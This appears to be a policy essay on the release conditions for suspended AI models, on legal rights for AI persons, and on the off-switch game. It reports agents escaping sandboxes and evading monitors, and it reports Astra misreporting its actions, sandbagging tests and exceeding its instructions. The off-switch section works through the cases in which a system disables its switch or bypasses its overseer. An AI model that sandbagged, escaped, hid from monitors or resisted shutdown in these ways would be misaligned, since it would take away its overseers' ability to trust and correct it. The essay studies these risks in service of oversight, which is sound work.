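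Early access to future models goes further. It could not make Fable 5 safer, and officials had access to Fable 5 before its launch. It may still be good policy, because testing a model before release is less disruptive than withdrawing it afterwards. The government could have asked every leading developer for the same access through the executive order of 2 June, without keeping one company's product offline.

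Other promises had even less to do with the fault. Anthropic offered the government a significant amount of computing power for testing and research, and dedicated teams to work on shared priorities. It also promised to work towards a common security standard for the industry, which would need competitors' agreement. Anthropic describes its list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so some of it may have been voluntary. But a company will find it hard to refuse requests while its best product is offline, and officials could easily use a suspension to obtain things they have no power to demand.

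A release letter should therefore separate the repair that ends the restriction from any promises about the future. If Anthropic later fell behind on joint research, for example, that should not be grounds for taking the repaired model offline.

### OpenAI's pauses and restarts

Developers also have to decide when to end their own restrictions. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew internal access to a model it had trained for long tasks, after employees saw it fail in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company turned those failures into new tests. Tests like these make a good release condition because engineers have to show that the model no longer does what led the company to withdraw access.

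The break-in at Hugging Face that month led to a larger pause. OpenAI stopped its leading models from working in research clusters if they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately, allowing some to resume under new controls and holding back the rest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks) on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones gave more evidence about the models' behaviour. Safety research moved to the new, more secure systems first, which makes sense because the other work could not safely restart without that research.

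OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. The company had explained in general terms what it was looking for but had not published a pass mark in advance, and it judged the result itself.

OpenAI did set a clear default for a smaller decision, whether to pause an activity. Staff are expected to pause it if monitoring raises a top-priority alert and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A weakness in this rule may have appeared on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around the internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety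 concerns*. Either this alert did not have top priority or staff did not follow the rule.

OpenAI then halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, but did not announce this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes the test behind the restart, in which OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. Some agents escaped from their sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them) and reached the live internet, and engineers repaired the flaws those agents had used. OpenAI reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

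That is stronger evidence than a promise to be careful, since the attackers did find serious flaws. But "trivially" does not rule out a difficult route, and an agent that runs for days may find one. Outsiders have also not fully checked the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that had carried out a pilot review, reported on 22 October that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

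In a separate case, OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra and set no restart date. The model had sometimes exceeded its instructions and misreported its own actions. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company hoped to train later versions from the same base model. OpenAI therefore abandoned one version but kept the base model's weights for another attempt, and a regulator could allow a developer to do the same.

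For much of this period Anthropic took a different position, insisting in mid-August that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue without slowing down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It later delayed the initial training of new leading models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the delay was unrelated to any security incident. Outsiders can easily check a fixed-length delay, but it can end without anyone showing that the models are safer.

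### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any leading reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a safety case as an argument about deploying a system. OpenAI applies the idea earlier, to training, when a model has no customers but may already be able to attack other people's computers.

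The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that cover the whole course of a training run. They say developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, and stop the run if the model recognises too often that it is being tested. Developers should also use versions of the model still in training to attack their own sandboxes, keep records that nobody can alter, and have a system that can pause a run automatically.

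In such an argument, a developer might claim that an agent cannot do serious damage over the internet during training because it has no route out, monitors would notice if it found one, and staff would stop the run in time. In the incident of 20 September, the agent found a route and the monitors noticed, but staff were slow to stop the run. To restart, the developer would have to close the route and show in a drill that it can now stop a run within minutes.

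Such an argument can fail if its parts depend on each other. Suppose an agent escapes in 1 run out of 100, and the monitors miss 1 escape in 20. If the two failures are independent, an agent escapes unnoticed in 1 run out of 2,000. But if the agent escapes by a method that also hides its actions, the monitors miss every escape, and an agent escapes unnoticed in 1 run out of 100. The flaw that METR and Redwood reported could have hidden agents' actions, which is a reason to test the protections together.

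By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and then to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a board committee. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group only makes recommendations, which can be rejected by company leaders who also have to worry about revenue and competitors. thezvi thinks full implementation would be a great improvement but doubts that it would be enough.

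OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that every developer prove that its safeguards are adequate each time its models are about to pass a set level of ability. They would measure ability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that laboratories cannot easily compare these scores, and that the scores do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits, according to InfoCom. A standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form by early 2027 might fill that role, but its founders would be judging one another's products.

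### How release conditions fail

A restriction discourages a developer most when the condition for lifting it keeps changing. In June, officials variously wanted the jailbreak fixed, the government's own systems strengthened and, by press accounts, guardrails that nobody could bypass. Reddie warns that rules that assume perfect technical control may leave no room for useful models. A government can avoid changing its demands by settling the condition on the day it issues the order. If testers find a different danger while the model is offline, officials should issue a new order with its own evidence and deadline.

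Developers can also change the conditions in their own favour. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may get ahead. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The worry about competitors is reasonable, but a restart condition that depends on what they do gives the public little assurance about the model itself.

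A repair may also stop only the reported technique. Engineers train a classifier on the examples they have, and it may learn the wording instead of the dangerous request behind it. Independent testers should therefore keep some variants secret until the repair is ready. They should also repeat the old attacks, since a later change can reopen a fixed flaw. OpenAI did this before it released Astra. But the variants have to stay close to the original fault, or the developer will again face a standard that keeps changing.

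Temporary restrictions can last for decades, as they have in export control. The Export Administration Act lapsed in August 2001, and President George W. Bush declared a national emergency to keep the controls in force. He and his successors renewed the emergency every year, even after Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. The annual deadline did little to end the emergency, because the president could renew it with a brief notice and, until the 2018 act, letting it lapse would have left a gap in the law.

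For an AI model, each renewal should therefore require new test results and a decision by someone who did not issue the original order. The law could also require a court's approval to extend a suspension beyond a fixed limit, perhaps 90 days. Officials might try to avoid the limit by letting an order lapse and issuing an identical one, so time under the earlier order should count towards the 90 days unless they have found a new fault.

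## Whether the AI system itself could be owed a fair procedure

The rights discussed so far belong to companies or people, but a future AI system might have rights of its own. Alexander and Simon conclude that the law would still let officials switch such a system off, provided that someone preserves its weights and stored state and an impartial body reviews the decision. They write that a ban on building one may be the best plan, and they offer theirs as a fallback in case somebody builds one anyway.

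### Which systems would qualify

The law treats both human beings and corporations as persons. Governments create corporations and can dissolve them, so an AI system with the legal status of a corporation would have no right that prevents its shutdown. Human beings are natural persons, whose fundamental rights do not depend on a government granting them. Shutting down an AI system therefore raises a question of rights only if the system also counts as a natural person.

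Alexander and Simon suggest that such a system might have to reason, govern itself, keep one identity over time, and have feelings or conscious experience. They say it should also be strongly inclined to act morally and able to keep promises. They leave the final list to lawmakers, but judge that current language models do not qualify. One obstacle is identity, because a single set of weights can run in billions of brief, overlapping instances, and it is unclear which of them could be held to a promise. A robot would be an easier case if all its thinking ran on its own hardware, which served no other system and held a memory that nobody could copy.

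The moral requirement excludes many of the systems that people fear most. A system that nobody can align with human values would probably not be a person on this account, so it would have no right of its own against being shut down. However, a natural person does not lose that status by becoming dangerous. A government that recognised a system as a person too readily would have to go through the full procedure to keep it offline. OpenAI's experience with Astra, which held back on tests without the monitors noticing, suggests how an examiner could wrongly recognise a system.

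### Existence and liberty

Alexander and Simon assume, as a working hypothesis, that an AI person would have a right to continued existence, comparable to the human right to life. They sketch several philosophical grounds for this right but do not develop them. For example, a follower of Kant would say that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. A follower of John Rawls might ask what rules people would choose if they did not know whether they would be humans or AI systems. The right would protect the system against permanent deletion and let it keep its accumulated state and a single identity.

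A suspension that preserves weights and state leaves all of this intact. It takes away the system's liberty, meaning its freedom to act in the world, but states may limit liberty for public safety, as they do in quarantine. Suspension is also milder than detaining a human, who experiences the confinement and ages during it. A suspended system experiences nothing. The paper compares its condition to dreamless sleep and adds that digital systems already pause between the steps of a computation, so a suspension is only a longer pause.

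They also claim that a suspended system gives up no future opportunities, which is plausible for a one-week suspension but not for a ten-year one. After ten years, its knowledge would be out of date, its colleagues might have retired, and the hardware it needs might no longer exist. A long suspension can therefore do serious harm even if the system never notices the time passing.

Proportionality, which requires the least restrictive adequate measure, then favours suspension over deletion. A suspended system cannot hurt anyone, so deleting it usually adds little safety and destroys everything the right protects. The main exception is theft, because deletion might be the only adequate measure if thieves were about to seize the only copy and nobody could move it. Alexander and Simon claim only that suspension would be lawful in almost every case relevant to safety and potentially adequate.

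### Anthropic's promise to keep old models

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It called this "a small and low-cost first step". Storing a model is much cheaper than serving it. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the cost of keeping models publicly available rises roughly in proportion to the number of models.

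Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the process includes an interview about the model's perspective on its retirement. The company gives safety and the possible welfare of its models as reasons for these measures. Alexander and Simon take no position on the welfare argument, but cite Anthropic's promise to preserve models as evidence that doing so need not bankrupt a developer.

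The promise covers less than the proposal would require. It applies to weights and does not mention stored state, such as a system's memories and unfinished work. This hardly matters for a chatbot that keeps no memories between conversations, but an AI person with years of memories could lose most of what distinguishes it from other copies of the same model. The promise also ends with the company, whereas a legal right to continued existence would need someone to take over the storage, and pay for it, if the developer went bankrupt.

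### Quarantine, review and trial

Alexander and Simon propose using a specialised AI system without personhood to monitor AI persons for danger. Their example is Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a panel at Davos, describes it as a system trained to make honest predictions without favouring a particular outcome. If an AI person showed predefined signs of danger, the monitor would immediately suspend it for a short period. AI persons would also promise to report any dangerous goals they detected in themselves.

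A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restart the system or keep it suspended. Since the system would be unconscious, an agent would speak for it, as a guardian does for an incapacitated patient. Each AI person could choose a human or another AI system as its agent in advance, and the board would appoint an agent for any that had not chosen one. Where security allowed, the system could instead attend in a virtual environment. The rules would be public, and the decision would have to rest on evidence and be open to appeal.

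If the board kept the system suspended, it would review the case regularly. The paper suggests that the government should have to justify each extension, perhaps by showing that no recent technique could correct the system without harming its autonomy. The government might also have to spend a certain amount each year on research into returning suspended systems to society. American courts would judge the arrangement by weighing the three factors from *Mathews*.

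A system that had already done serious harm would go from quarantine to a trial, where its agent would represent it and the prosecution would face a higher burden of proof than the board does. The penalty could include permanent alteration or deletion. Under this proposal, deletion is considered equivalent to execution, so countries that have abolished the death penalty might have to rule it out.

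### Where the procedure could fail

Alexander and Simon accept that an endless suspension is equivalent to deletion. They propose periodic review as a remedy but set no limit on the number of extensions. If nobody knows how to correct a system, the government can truthfully say so at every review, and the system stays off forever without anyone having decided to destroy it. They also suggest that a quarantined system might continue in a virtual world of its choice when there is little risk of escape. To soften the problem of endless extensions, the law could require the government, after a fixed number of years, either to offer the system this option or to prove to a court that it would be too dangerous.

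The monitor will also make mistakes. Suppose it checks a million AI persons every day and wrongly flags one in 100,000. It would suspend ten harmless systems a day, or 3,650 a year. Each mistake would do little harm if the board corrected it within days, but a slow board would soon have a backlog of systems that had done nothing wrong. Failing to flag a dangerous system could be worse, because a method of deceiving the monitor might work for every system it watches.

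Testing would also complicate an agent's challenge to the monitor's finding. Investigators can test a suspended language model by running it thousands of times, but if the system is a person, each test might wake it or create a second person with the same memories. Without rules for such tests, the board would have to choose between violating the system's rights and deciding without the best evidence.

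The authors expect that suspending systems for predicted danger may be the most controversial part of their plan, just as confining people based on predictions is controversial. They point to existing practices such as reoffending risk scores, no-fly lists and laws that keep some sex offenders confined after their sentences. These precedents show that American law sometimes tolerates acting on such predictions, but not that the predictions are accurate.

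Treatment raises another problem, because the equivalent of court-ordered psychiatric treatment for an AI person would be retraining. If engineers changed its values enough to make it safe, the system they restarted might no longer be the same person, in which case the treatment would have violated the right that the suspension was meant to respect. The paper expresses hope that education can be distinguished from brainwashing, but does not explain how a court would draw the line.

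Storing weights is cheap, but hearings, agents, secure buildings and research are not. The paper acknowledges that society would have to accept these costs, and that some risk would remain because a preserved system might cause harm again after its release.

### The off-switch game

A legal power to switch a system off is of little use if the system prevents anyone from exercising that power. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an action but does not know how much the action would benefit or harm a human. The robot can act without consulting her, propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off. Any outcome in which the robot is off has a value of zero. The robot's only goal is to do what is best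 for the human.

Suppose a robot's action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 to the human overseeing it. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is half of 10 minus half of 20, or −5. If it waits for her decision and she always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is half of 10 plus half of zero, or +5. Waiting is therefore better than acting at once or switching itself off, which is worth zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

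A less reliable human changes the result. If she judges correctly with probability p, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

½ × 10p − ½ × 20(1 − p) = 15p − 10.

This falls to zero when she is right two times in three. If she is right less often than that, the robot should switch itself off. It still has no reason to disable the switch, because it expects the action to do more harm than good.

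If the values are +20 and −10 instead, acting at once is worth +5 and waiting is worth 15p − 5. If the human is right less than two-thirds of the time, waiting is worse than acting, so the robot should bypass her in her own interest.

| How often the human judges correctly | Value of waiting if the action is worth +10 or −20 | Value of waiting if the action is worth +20 or −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 5 | 10 |
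| 90% | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| 80% | 2 | 7 |
| Two-thirds | 0 | 5 |
| 50% | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Best alternative to waiting | 0 (switch itself off) | 5 (act at once) |

The robot waits for a human because it is uncertain how much its action is worth. If it were sure that the action was worth +5, waiting for a human who is right 99 per cent of the time would be worth only 4.95, so it should act at once. Sometimes people would want it to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They also find that designers cannot just make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

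A fixed error rate is a simplification, since the human in the original model makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and describes the original assumptions about both as typically unrealistic. The model is also limited because the robot can learn about the action's value only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

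### What a guarantee of reversible suspension adds

The robot in this game does not value its own survival. Alexander and Simon extend the reasoning to a system that also counts a shutdown as a loss to itself. They argue that a credible promise of reversible suspension would make that loss much smaller.

In the first example, suppose the human always judges correctly, but the system counts its permanent deletion as a loss of 30. Acting at once is still worth −5. Waiting is now worth half of 10 minus half of 30, or −10, so the system does better by disabling the switch, even though it expects to cause harm. If shutdown is only a reversible suspension, which the system counts as a loss of 2, waiting is worth half of 10 minus half of 2, or +4, and the system does better by leaving the switch alone. Waiting is the better choice whenever the loss is below 20.

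The system also has to believe the promise. If it thinks the government will keep its word with probability q and will otherwise delete it, its expected loss is 2q + 30(1 − q), which is below 20 when q is above about 36 per cent. A system that counted deletion as a loss of 100 would need to be about 82 per cent confident. Governments that let suspensions drag on would therefore weaken other systems' incentive to accept one.

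A guarantee addresses a system's interest in surviving, but the system can still have a reason to resist if it believes it knows better than the people in charge. In the example with +20 and −10, a system that expects the human to be right only half the time should bypass her even if it loses nothing by being suspended.

### The case against rights, and the reply

Bengio, whose design Alexander and Simon would use as the monitor, opposes rights for AI systems. Landymore's *Drive to Survive* quotes his warning to the Guardian that leading models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that giving them rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down".

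Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that controlling a highly capable system will be hard in any case, and may be impossible if the system believes it has rights. He objects that Anthropic trains Claude on a document that treats Claude's moral status as an open question, so Claude's expressions of uncertainty are evidence only of that training. He also thinks consciousness probably arises only in living things. According to Mint's *'Will have disastrous impact on humanity'*, he wants developers to keep speculation about a model's inner life out of its training and publish it separately for review.

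A year earlier, Suleyman had warned that people who believe AI systems have a right not to be shut down may demand legal protection for them and come into conflict with those who disagree, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious Is ‘Dangerous’*.

Future of Life Institute's *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken* records that the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Max Tegmark, the institute's president, discussed AI at Davos in January 2026. Alexander and Simon cite the pair for the view that granting robots rights and then building superintelligence would be "the dumbest thing we've ever done in human history". In another session, summarised in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, Harari compared the arrival of millions of AI systems to an immigration crisis, partly because the systems might be loyal to foreign companies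 or governments. He asked leaders whether their countries would recognise them as legal persons.

Alexander and Simon reply that people would keep their right to protection from dangerous AI, and that the law already lets states restrict one person's liberty to protect others. They add that denying a capable system any rights could make it less safe, because a system that people may delete at will has little reason to cooperate. Following a procedure to switch off a cooperative system may be easier than overpowering one that resists.

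This only partly answers Bengio's objection. Officials could suspend a dangerous AI person immediately, before any hearing, so rights would not prevent an emergency shutdown. But they could no longer delete it at will or keep it off without giving reasons, and a board might order them to restart a system they still considered dangerous. Whether these restrictions are worth accepting depends largely on whether rights would make such systems cooperate, which nobody can test yet.

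Suleyman's point about training raises a different problem for the proposal. If a developer can train a model to speak as though it had interests, or as though it had none, an examiner cannot rely on what the model reports about itself. Recognition would have to depend on other evidence, and scientists have not agreed on what would count. Simon, Bengio and others have studied this question and found no obvious technical barrier to building systems with the properties that leading theories associate with consciousness.

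Suleyman also supports his case with the July attack on Hugging Face, asking how much more dangerous the agents would have been if they had believed that people were violating their rights. The incident is weak evidence either way, since on his account the agents coordinated the attack without believing this.

The two sides disagree less about whether to build such systems. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, reports that Suleyman said in November that he would change his position if evidence of consciousness emerged, but that developing conscious AI would be reckless. The Future of Life Institute has led a declaration calling for a ban on legal personhood for AI, and several American states have passed or proposed laws that deny it. Under Alexander and Simon's theory, such a law could not take away the rights of a system that was a natural person,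 but it could leave that system with no agent to speak for it and no board to hear its case.
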